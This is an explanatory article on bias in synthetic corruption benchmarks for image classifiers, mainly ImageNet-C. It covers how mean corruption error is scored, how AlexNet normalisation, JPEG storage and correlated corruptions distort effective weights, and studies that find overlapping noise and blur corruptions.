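# Bias in synthetic corruption benchmarks for image classifiers

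## What is a synthetic corruption benchmark, and how is a model scored on it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "lighthouse", to a picture. Researchers usually measure its accuracy on clean photographs similar to its training images. Everyday cameras also produce grainy, blurred, fogged and badly compressed pictures, and a classifier that is highly accurate on clean photographs can fail on these even when a person has no trouble. A synthetic corruption benchmark measures that failure in a repeatable way. Researchers alter every image in a labelled test set with a fixed list of algorithms, then count how often a model still gives the right label.

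Each algorithm on the list is a corruption, which degrades or alters an image's appearance but leaves the correct label unchanged. For example, an algorithm might draw snow over a photo of a frog, which would still be labeled "frog." Designers apply each corruption at several preset strengths, or severities. The method needs no new photographs or labels, and it allows a controlled comparison because the same pictures appear in clean and corrupted form. Its weakness is that the score depends on which few corruptions the designers pick from the thousands that would fit the definition.

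### ImageNet-C

The standard benchmark of this type is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes; the validation set holds 50,000 of them. They then wrote fifteen corruptions, which they sorted into four families:

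- Noise: Gaussian noise (the grain of a photograph taken in low light), shot noise (the randomness that comes from light arriving in discrete particles) and impulse noise (coloured specks of the kind that bit errors cause).
- Blur: defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, motion blur from a fast-moving camera, and zoom blur from a camera moving rapidly towards the object.
- Weather: snow, frost on a lens or window, fog, and changes in brightness.
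- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions of the image), pixelation, and the artefacts of JPEG compression.

Each family groups distortions with a similar everyday origin. Experiments are needed to tell whether a classifier that copes with one distortion in a family also copes with the others.

Every corruption comes at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. For Gaussian noise, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) lists the five standard deviations as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Hendrycks and Dietterich also added random variation within a severity where they could, for example by giving each image its own fog cloud.

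When comparing results across papers, it matters which version of the images each one used. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, objected that this alters the corruptions, and reported results both on the released files and on twelve of the corruptions without the added compression. Other versions, such as CIFAR-10-C, use small images of 32 by 32 pixels. In the first version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that robustness on images that small does not predict robustness on larger ones.

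The benchmark also includes four extra corruptions, one per family, for tuning a model before the test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Some researchers include these in the test itself. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, counts nineteen corruptions in ImageNet-C.

### From errors to a single score

Scoring begins with the top-1 error, the share of images on which the model's first guess is wrong. Write $E^{f}_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Raw errors are hard to compare across corruptions, since fog often hides an object far more thoroughly than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that serves as a yardstick of difficulty. The corruption error (CE) is the model's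 error summed over the five severities, divided by AlexNet's error summed over the same images:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the plain average of the fifteen values:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

Researchers usually report both as percentages. Lower is better, and AlexNet always scores 100 by construction. The division also makes a percentage point of error count for more on corruptions that AlexNet handled well.

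Hendrycks and Dietterich report the following values for ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that many robustness papers use as their test model. The last column is for the relative measure explained below.

| Family | Corruption | AlexNet's average error (%) | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Noise | Shot | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Noise | Impulse | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
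| Blur | Defocus | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Blur | Glass | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Blur | Motion | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Blur | Zoom | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Weather | Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Weather | Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Weather | Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Digital | Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
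| Digital | JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

The fifteen CE values add up to 1,153, so their mean is 76.9. The paper reports an mCE of 76.7; the small difference comes from rounding the individual values.

ResNet-50's score of 76.7 means that its error rate is, on average over the corruptions, about 77% of AlexNet's. Multiplying each CE by AlexNet's error rate on that corruption gives ResNet-50's own error rate, which is about 71% on Gaussian noise (0.80 × 88.6) and about 32% on brightness (0.57 × 56.5). The average over all fifteen corruptions is roughly 61%, which agrees with the 39.2% accuracy that Rusak and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. On clean images, the same network's error rate is about 24%.

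The mCE mixes two things, though. A model can have a low mCE because corruptions do it little harm, or simply because it is a better classifier all round and makes fewer mistakes on every kind of picture. To separate them, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative corruption error, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds. They subtract the model's error on clean images at each severity, and do the same for AlexNet:

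$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is the average of these ratios over the fifteen corruptions. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% on clean images to about 70.9%, an increase of 47.0 points. AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45.1 points. The ratio is 104%, so the noise raises ResNet-50's error slightly more than AlexNet's, even though ResNet-50 has the lower error on both clean and noisy images.

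ResNet-50's relative mCE over all corruptions is 105.0, so it improved considerably on AlexNet by mCE but not at all by relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet came from better accuracy in general. However, DenseNet-121, a network with many more connections between its layers, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8), which shows that the benchmark measures something clean accuracy doesn't.

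Not everyone uses these formulas. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reports plain mean accuracy, for which higher is better. Lopes and colleagues divide a model's errors by those of their own baseline network in some columns and by AlexNet's in others, so the same ResNet-50 has an mCE of 1.00 in one column and 0.753 in another. Part of the difference arises because the first column also leaves out three corruptions and the extra JPEG compression. Two scores are comparable only if they use the same formula, baseline and list of corruptions.

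### The purpose of the score

Hendrycks and Dietterich give a formal definition of what they want to measure. Corruption robustness is the accuracy to expect when the corruption itself is a random draw:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, drawn from the usual distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of images, and $c$ is a corruption drawn from a set $C$ with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the real world. The formula gives the model's average chance of classifying a corrupted image correctly. Much of the earlier work on robustness instead concerned the worst case, in which an adversary searches for a tiny change to the image that will fool a particular model.

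ImageNet-C approximates this definition only loosely. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose corruptions that they considered frequent in natural images, but the mCE weights all fifteen equally, regardless of how often each occurs. A car camera in a northern winter and an office scanner would need quite different weights. The mCE therefore estimates average accuracy under the definition only if the fifteen corruptions, in equal parts, resemble the images the model will be used on.

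Hendrycks and Dietterich also make the more ambitious claim that work that improves the score should indicate general gains in robustness, "as the corruptions are diverse and numerous". Their stated goal is to evaluate models on novel corruptions, and they compare models with people, who cope easily with a photo filter they have never seen. On this reading, the fifteen corruptions are a sample of many possible ones, and the particular method used to generate the fog doesn't matter.

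An experiment by Hendrycks and Dietterich shows why a benchmark needs several kinds of corruption. They ran a standard denoising algorithm over the images before giving them to ResNet-50. This might have improved the score on a test made only of noise, but on ImageNet-C the mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think this was probably because the algorithm smoothed away fine detail in images with other kinds of damage. They also note that a fixed public list of corruptions stops researchers from changing the test or reporting only the distortions on which their method does well.

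### Training for robustness without training on the test

The fifteen corruptions can stand in for unfamiliar ones only if the model has not been trained on them. The 2018 version of the paper barred training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. In the 2019 version, training on the test corruptions "is discouraged", and researchers who do it should say so clearly. They may train on any other data, including images with other distortions such as uniform noise, and may use routine cropping and mirroring. The rule exists because networks can learn to handle one distortion without getting much better at handling similar ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an experiment by Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in which training on one type of blur was not enough to make a network handle other blurs. A model trained on the test corruptions can therefore earn a score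 that overstates its robustness to other corruptions.

The rule leaves room for data augmentation, that is, training on transformed copies of the training images. Six such methods recur in the research on ImageNet-C:

- AutoAugment, from *AutoAugment* by Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), uses a search algorithm to find the sequences of simple image operations, such as shearing or inverting colours, that give the best accuracy on held-out images.
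- Stylized-ImageNet, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), is a copy of ImageNet in which the style of a randomly chosen painting replaces each image's own texture, so that a network has to rely on shape.
- Patch Gaussian, from Lopes and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to one randomly placed square of each training image.
- AugMix, from *AugMix* by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), blends an image with several randomly altered copies of it and penalises the network for giving different predictions on the different versions.
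- Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), from Rusak and colleagues, trains the classifier together with a second network that learns to produce the noise most confusing to it.
- DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), distorts images by passing them through image-to-image networks with random disturbances inside.

In practice, it is hard to separate permitted training from discouraged training. AutoAugment's sixteen operations include contrast and brightness, which are on the ImageNet-C list. AugMix removed these and three others (colour, sharpness, and the blanking-out of patches) to keep training and test apart. Rusak and colleagues point out that one of the operations AugMix kept, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image, produces images that look a lot like the result of JPEG compression.

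When Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. They put the second figure in brackets because Gaussian noise is part of the test. They also gave the result without the three noise corruptions, where accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, a gain less than half as large. Some of the improvement was therefore transfer to blur, weather and digital effects, but a good part of it came from training on a corruption in the test. Training on speckle noise, which is not one of the fifteen test corruptions, gave 46.4% on the full benchmark. This follows the rule against training on the test corruptions, although speckle noise is similar to the noises in the test.

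### Test sets of real images

Other test sets use images without algorithmic damage to measure robustness to a natural shift, a change in images that arises in the world or in the way people collect data.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. Existing models were roughly 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, selected because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong. ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks and colleagues published together with DeepAugment, has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 classes. ImageNet-Sketch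 contains black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), ObjectNet contains crowd-sourced photographs for which the organisers controlled the background, object rotation and viewpoint.

A fixed list of synthetic corruptions can be a poor guide to general robustness for two reasons. The list may be poorly balanced, meaning that its score reflects robustness to some of its corruptions much more than to others. It may also have poor coverage, meaning that a model can do well on the whole list and still fail on other corruptions.

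## How much does each corruption count in the final score?

Some corruptions influence the mean corruption error (mCE) much more than others, even though it is a plain average of fifteen numbers, one per corruption. A corruption's effective weight, or how much the final score varies with robustness to it, depends on the list of corruptions, the scoring formula, how the images are stored, and how strongly performance on one corruption correlates with performance on others.

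### Family size

ImageNet-C has three noise corruptions and four each in blur, weather and digital effects, so an equal average gives noise 20% of the weight and each of the other families 26.7%. Noise and blur together make up seven of the fifteen corruptions, or almost half of the score, while fog is one of the fifteen.

These shares depend on how finely Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each family. If they had counted horizontal and vertical motion blur as two corruptions, blur's share would have risen to five sixteenths, or 31%, although the benchmark would have tested little new. Statisticians who build social and economic indices have the same problem. *Chapter 6 Weights*, a guide to weighting an index of 27 indicators, warns that equal weights can count correlated indicators twice. It also notes that weighting indicators equally gives unequal weights to the groups that contain them.

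### AlexNet's errors as weights

Dividing by AlexNet's errors makes easy and hard corruptions comparable, but it also sets weights. If $\bar{E}^{f}_{c}$ is model $f$'s error on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities, and $A_c$ is AlexNet's, then

$$\mathrm{mCE}^{f} = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{15\,A_c}\,\bar{E}^{f}_{c}$$

One percentage point of error on corruption $c$ therefore moves the mCE by $1/(15\,A_c)$ points.

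OpenMMLab's open-source image classification toolkit lists AlexNet's error rates for the fifteen corruptions in its scoring code, *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error*. They range from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise. The mCE divides by these rates, so a point of error on brightness counts 1.63 times as much as a point on impulse noise. The relative mCE is much more uneven because it divides by the error each corruption adds to AlexNet's error on clean images, which is only 13 points for brightness but 49 for impulse noise.

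| Corruption | AlexNet's error (%) | Change in mCE per point of error | Change in relative mCE per point of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5 | 0.118 | 0.51 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 0.110 | 0.39 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 0.103 | 0.32 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 0.081 | 0.17 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 0.072 | 0.14 |

The last column assumes that the model's clean error stays the same. Brightness, JPEG and elastic transformation are a fifth of the corruptions but have 37% of the weight per point of error in the relative mCE.

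Dividing by AlexNet's error reduces the weight of the three noise corruptions, because AlexNet did badly on all of them. Their combined weight per point of error falls from 20% to about 17% in the mCE, while the digital family's rises from 27% to about 30%.

The choice of baseline can change which model scores better, although any baseline puts the scores on a common scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is wrong on every image, which would make the mCE equal to the plain average error. Suppose that model A has ten points less error than model B on brightness, that B has twelve points less than A on impulse noise, and that they are equal on everything else. B then has the lower average error by 0.13 points, but A has the lower mCE by 0.31 points when the baseline is AlexNet, the standard choice.

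Hendrycks and Dietterich's main table shows this effect in seven networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-50. The networks' raw errors, recovered by multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error rate on that corruption, vary by similar amounts on brightness and Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of about 9.5 and 8.8 points. After division by AlexNet's error rates, the standard deviations are 16.9 and 9.9. Brightness therefore separates these networks much more than Gaussian noise does, mainly because AlexNet has a lower error rate on it.

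### JPEG compression in every image

The released ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, so a model's sensitivity to compression can affect all fifteen corruption errors, not only the one meant to measure it.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) measured how compressing the corrupted images affects accuracy. It tested two Inception v3 convolutional networks, an ordinary one and one trained with Gaussian noise, on the benchmark's released files, which are compressed, and on images corrupted in memory and left uncompressed. On Gaussian noise at the highest severity, the noise-trained network classified 57% of the images correctly in memory but only 10% from the files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. In one example, the network recognised a noisy space shuttle with 99% confidence but labelled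 the compressed version a submarine.

The table below shows how many percentage points of accuracy the noise training added, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Gain in memory | Gain on the released files |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +27.2 | +3.7 |
| Shot noise | +28.8 | +4.5 |
| Impulse noise | +28.4 | +3.0 |
| Defocus blur | +3.1 | +1.8 |
| Glass blur | +13.0 | +10.5 |
| Zoom blur | +1.4 | +3.0 |
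| Fog | −6.0 | −0.1 |
| Contrast | −6.2 | −0.2 |

JPEG compression removes most of the benefit of noise training on the three noise corruptions and hides almost all of the harm noise training does on fog and contrast. No single correction could undo both effects. The benefit on noise probably shrinks because compression changes the fine grain of an image, so the noise in the files differs slightly from the pure Gaussian noise used in training.

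Lopes and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Training a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise reduced its mCE by 10% on their twelve uncompressed corruptions, but by only 2% on the fifteen released ones. When the noise corruptions were excluded, the reduction was about 1% in both versions. The two versions use different corruption lists and baselines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that storage matters most for the noise corruptions.

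There are still good reasons to use the stored files. Many corruptions are partly random, and Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the stored images in their code notes because they make the test "deterministic and consistent". Compressed noise may also be closer to the noise in everyday photographs, since a camera's sensor produces grain before the camera saves the picture, often as a JPEG.

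Some researchers report both versions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), a comparison of many ImageNet models, tests in-memory and stored corruptions separately because compression can greatly affect accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) does the same and reports that the two versions sometimes differ significantly.

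Mixing results from compressed files and in-memory images produces misleading scores. AlexNet's published error rates come from the compressed files, so dividing a model's in-memory errors by them makes its corruption error too low. Ford and colleagues' ordinary Inception v3 has an error of 63.4% on Gaussian noise from the files and 59.7% in memory. Dividing both by AlexNet's published error would give corruption errors of about 72 and 67. CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because it is distributed as uncompressed arrays.

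### Corruptions that rise and fall together

Even with equal family sizes, no divisor and no compression, the corruptions could have unequal effective weights. If models that do well on one type of noise also do well on the others, the noise scores all shift a model's average in the same direction.

Let $X_c$ be a model's score on corruption $c$, and let $M$ be the average of its scores on all $n$ corruptions. Over a group of models, the covariance of one corruption's score with the average is

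$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_c, M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(X_c, X_d)$$

How much a corruption counts in the final score is the mean of its covariances with every corruption on the list, including itself. A corruption with several near-duplicates has many large terms in this mean, while one unrelated to the rest has only its own variance.

A small invented benchmark with three types of noise and a brightness change shows the size of the effect. Every score has a variance of 1, the scores for each pair of noises have a correlation of 0.9, and the brightness score is uncorrelated with the noise scores.

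- The covariance of each noise with the average is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0)/4 = 0.70.
- The covariance of brightness with the average is 1/4 = 0.25.
- The variance of the average is (4 + 6 × 0.9)/16 = 0.5875, so its standard deviation is about 0.77.

Dividing each covariance by 0.77 gives the correlation with the final score, which is about 0.91 for each noise and 0.33 for brightness. All four corruptions have a nominal weight of 25%, but brightness accounts for only 11% of the variance of the final score (0.33 squared), and the noises together account for the other 89%. A researcher could predict a model's final score quite well from any one of the noises, but only poorly from brightness.

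Removing a duplicate corruption from the benchmark doesn't remove its influence on the final score. If the designers dropped shot noise and impulse noise and kept only Gaussian noise and brightness, the score would still correlate at 0.64 with shot noise and at 0.71 with Gaussian noise. Shot noise would have nearly as much effective weight as Gaussian noise, even though its nominal weight would be zero.

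Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied the same problem in five composite indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. They found that an indicator's declared importance was often very different from its actual influence on the index, and that correlations between indicators often prevented designers from achieving the importance they wanted with any non-negative weights.

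For image corruptions, such correlations probably arise partly because training on one distortion helps with others that look similar. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) altered copies of each CIFAR-10 image with geometric operations such as shifting, overlaid the copies, and trained networks on the results. None of the operations was a blur, but overlaid, shifted copies look blurred, and these networks did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean images. Training with colour changes gave no such gain. A method that makes images resemble several corruptions at once can therefore earn credit for each of them.

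The correlations also depend on which models are compared. The toy example assumes that brightness and noise are unrelated, but across the seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's table, the corruption errors for brightness and Gaussian noise have a correlation of about 0.93. Better networks make fewer mistakes on everything, which hides any difference between the corruptions. Seven networks, including AlexNet, are too few for a precise estimate, but one would expect a high correlation when the models differ mainly in overall quality.

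The effective weights of ImageNet-C's corruptions change when researchers compare training methods on a single network. In tests by Lopes and colleagues, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square of each training image, reduced a ResNet-50's corruption errors on all three noises but slightly raised its error on brightness, from 0.582 to 0.592. The three noises are 20% of the benchmark's corruptions but accounted for about 44% of the total improvement. Effective weights matter most in comparisons of methods that target particular corruptions.

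Even a corruption with no near-duplicates can dominate a comparison if models differ unusually widely on it. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a lower clean error than AlexNet (41.8% against 43.5%) but a worse mCE, at 104.4. Its corruption error on JPEG artefacts is 134, which accounts for about half of the gap between the two networks' mCEs.

### Averaging within families first

One remedy is to average the scores within each family and then average the families. In the toy benchmark, the final score would be half the mean of the three noises and half brightness. Each noise would then correlate with the final score at about 0.67, and brightness at 0.72.

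| | Plain average | Noises averaged first |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of each noise with the score | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of brightness with the score | 0.33 | 0.72 |

This method also makes the score less sensitive to how finely the designers divide a family. If they added a fourth noise of the same kind, brightness's correlation with the plain average would fall from 0.33 to 0.25, while its correlation with the score that averages the noises first would stay at 0.72.

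Averaging by family works only if the corruptions are grouped well. Noise is the smallest family in ImageNet-C, so averaging by family would raise its share of the score from 20% to 25%, and each individual noise would count for 8.3% instead of 6.7%. If noise already has too much influence, this would make the problem worse. If classifiers that are robust to noise also tend to be robust to some blurs, two of the four families overlap, and the score would still count the same ability twice. Experiments are needed to find out whether they overlap and to choose the groups.

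### Why no weighting is neutral

Even if designers knew the correlations perfectly, they would still have to decide what the score is for. Suppose model P has a 40% error on each of the four corruptions in the toy benchmark, while model Q has 50% on each noise and 20% on brightness.

- With equal weights for corruptions, P is better, with an average error of 40% against 42.5%.
- With equal weights for families, Q is better, with 35% against 40%.
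- With weights that follow real-world frequency, the answer depends on the images. P is better if more than two thirds of the corrupted pictures are noisy, and Q is better if fewer are.

All of these results are correct, but they measure different things. Weighting every corruption equally measures average performance on this particular list. Weighting every family equally measures performance over broad kinds of damage, but someone has to judge what those kinds are. Weighting by frequency estimates how often the model will be wrong in a particular use, which requires data about that use.

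Correlation is a problem for only some of these purposes. If a security camera works mostly at night and nearly all its bad pictures are grainy, a score that closely tracks noise robustness is right for that camera, even if the types of noise are strongly correlated. The same score would be a poor guide to how a model performs on unfamiliar corruptions, because testing on three similar types of noise provides little more evidence about that than testing on one.

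ImageNet-C combines two of these aims, since its definition of robustness is based on real-world frequency but its score is an equal average. The score also weights the five severities equally, so a point of error on barely visible noise counts as much as a point on noise that almost destroys the picture, although the two are unlikely to be equally common. Even with equal weights, one severity can account for much of the difference between two networks. In Ford and colleagues' in-memory tests on contrast, the ordinary network beat the noise-trained one by 1.7 points at the lowest severity and by 13.4 points at the fourth, which accounted for 43% of the total difference.

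If researchers publish all fifteen errors alongside the average, readers can weight them differently to suit a particular use. In the notes to their code, Hendrycks and Dietterich recommend checking the individual errors and warn that some methods help with certain corruptions but hurt with others, and that some are "exceptional against noise corruptions".

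## Does ImageNet-C test some kinds of robustness several times over?

ImageNet-C does test some kinds of robustness several times over, at least for convolutional networks. A network trained on one of its noise types becomes much more robust to the other noise types, and usually somewhat more robust to frosted-glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. Fog and brightness have much less in common with the other corruptions. A training method that makes a network ignore fine detail can therefore raise its scores on many of the fifteen corruptions through what is largely one improvement.

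It is hard to tell from finished models whether two corruptions test the same kind of robustness, because better models make fewer mistakes on every corruption. A training experiment avoids this problem by comparing two networks that are alike except that one trained on a certain corruption. Any clear difference between them on another corruption must then come from that training.

### How the overlapping score works

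Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, turned this experiment into a number, the overlapping score. For two corruptions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, the procedure has six steps:

1. Apply each corruption to the training images, which gives two corrupted training sets.
2. Train three networks with the same architecture and settings: one on clean images only, one with $c_1$ added to its training and one with $c_2$ added.
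3. Apply each corruption to the test images.
4. Measure all three networks' accuracy on the clean test images and on both corrupted versions.
5. Divide each accuracy on corrupted images by the same network's accuracy on clean images. The result is the network's robustness to that corruption.
6. Combine the robustness values into the score.

Robustness here is the share of a network's clean accuracy that survives the corruption. A network that gets 80% of clean images right and 40% of noisy ones has a robustness to noise of 0.5. Write $R^{0}_{c}$ for the clean-trained network's robustness to corruption $c$, and $R^{1}_{c}$ and $R^{2}_{c}$ for the robustness of the networks that trained with $c_1$ and $c_2$. The score is

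$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{1}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}}{R^{2}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}} + \frac{R^{2}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}{R^{1}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

The left-hand fraction is the improvement in robustness to $c_2$ from training on $c_1$, divided by the improvement from training on $c_2$ itself. A value of 0.8 means that training on $c_1$ gave 80% of the benefit of training on $c_2$. The other fraction is the same with the corruptions swapped. The score is the average of the two fractions, or zero if that average is negative. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the same corruption, both fractions equal 1, so the score is 1.

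Here is an invented example with two noises, grain and specks. All three networks classify 80% of clean images correctly.

| Network | Accuracy on grain | Robustness to grain | Accuracy on specks | Robustness to specks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 40% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.40 |
| Trained with grain | 72% | 0.90 | 56% | 0.70 |
| Trained with specks | 68% | 0.85 | 64% | 0.80 |

Training with grain raises robustness to specks by 0.30, which is 0.75 of the 0.40 gained by training with specks. Training with specks raises robustness to grain by 0.35, which is 0.875 of the 0.40 gained by training with grain. The overlapping score is the average of these two ratios, about 0.81. Adding the second noise to a benchmark that already has the first would therefore provide little new information.

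The average can also hide a large difference between the two ratios. Suppose that, on noisy images, training on haze gives 90% of the benefit of training on noise, but that training on noise makes a network worse on hazy images. If robustness to haze starts at 0.60, rises to 0.90 with haze training and falls to 0.51 with noise training, the second ratio is −0.09/0.30, or −0.3. The overlapping score is then (0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Two corruptions that each gave 30% of the other's benefit would have the same score, although a developer would want to treat the two cases differently.

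### Which corruptions overlap in ImageNet-C

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions. They used ImageNet-100, which keeps every tenth ImageNet class, and two convolutional architectures, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. They corrupted half of the images in each training batch. Scoring all 105 pairs required only one network per corruption for each architecture, so the experiment took thirty trainings and two weeks on a single graphics card.

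The three noises overlap strongly with one another. Laugros and colleagues also found significant overlap within a wider group of corruptions that damage image texture: the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. The two architectures gave very similar results, which the researchers take as a sign that the score doesn't depend on the architecture. That is reasonable for convolutional networks, but testing two of them on the same 100 classes doesn't show whether it holds for transformers, which process images differently.

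The wider group contains nine of the fifteen corruptions, which gives it 60% of the nominal weight. Averaging within each of the benchmark's four families first would raise that share slightly, to 62.5%. Noise and blur would get 25% each, and pixelation and JPEG, which make up half of the digital family, would together get another 12.5%.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) test for redundancy more directly, though on the small images of CIFAR-10-C. For each corruption, they trained a network on the others at the same severity and tested it on the one left out. If training on the others makes a network robust to the missing corruption, that corruption adds little to the benchmark. They could not apply motion blur and snow during training, so the results cover thirteen corruptions. The table shows how much each of eleven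 of these lowers accuracy relative to clean images.

| Corruption left out | Accuracy lost after clean training (points) | Accuracy lost after training on the others (points) | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 11.7 | 0.5 | 96% |
| Shot noise | 28.5 | 2.0 | 93% |
| Pixelation | 23.1 | 1.8 | 92% |
| Zoom blur | 15.8 | 1.3 | 92% |
| Impulse noise | 42.0 | 5.3 | 87% |
| Glass blur | 39.5 | 10.4 | 74% |
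| Elastic | 10.3 | 3.3 | 68% |
| Contrast | 14.0 | 5.3 | 62% |
| JPEG | 16.2 | 7.4 | 54% |
| Fog | 6.3 | 4.9 | 23% |
| Brightness | 1.3 | 1.4 | none |

A network trained on every corruption in the list except shot noise, including two other kinds of noise, loses almost no accuracy on shot noise. Results for most blurs and pixelation are similar. Fog is the opposite extreme, since training on the other corruptions recovers less than a quarter of the accuracy lost to it. Brightness reduces accuracy so little on these images that its row is not informative. JPEG is more independent here than the overlapping scores suggest, perhaps because the images are so small or because this list differs slightly from ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions.

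For ImageNet itself, Yin and colleagues' results show how much the repetition can inflate an average. They trained a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise and tested it on twelve of the corruptions, applied in memory so that JPEG compression didn't interfere. Its average accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher than an ordinary ResNet-50's, and its accuracy on each of the three noise corruptions was about 25 points higher. Averaging the three noise results and counting them as a single corruption reduces the overall gain to 2.8 points. Both figures are correct, but more than half of the apparent improvement comes from testing noise three times instead of once.

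### Do robust models improve most where the benchmark overlaps most?

Laugros and colleagues count a benchmark as unbalanced if its score follows one corruption more closely than another. Almost any real list would fail that test to some degree, so the size of the differences is what matters. They looked for these differences by averaging each corruption's overlapping scores with the others, much as one would average its covariances.

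They then divided ImageNet-C into the eight corruptions that contribute most to the overlaps (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven (snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic transformation and JPEG). An ordinary ResNet-50 and four versions with robust training had the following mean corruption errors. SIN+IN was trained on both Stylized-ImageNet and ordinary ImageNet, and the brackets give the change from the ordinary ResNet-50.

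| ResNet-50 version | Mean CE, noises, blurs and pixelation | Mean CE, other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 |
| SIN+IN | 71 (−10) | 68 (−5) |
| AugMix | 66 (−15) | 65 (−8) |
| ANT | 60 (−21) | 68 (−5) |
| DeepAugment | 59 (−22) | 63 (−10) |

All four methods improved more on the noises, blurs and pixelation than on the other corruptions. These make up 53% of the benchmark's corruptions but account for 68% (AugMix) to 83% (ANT) of the total improvement.

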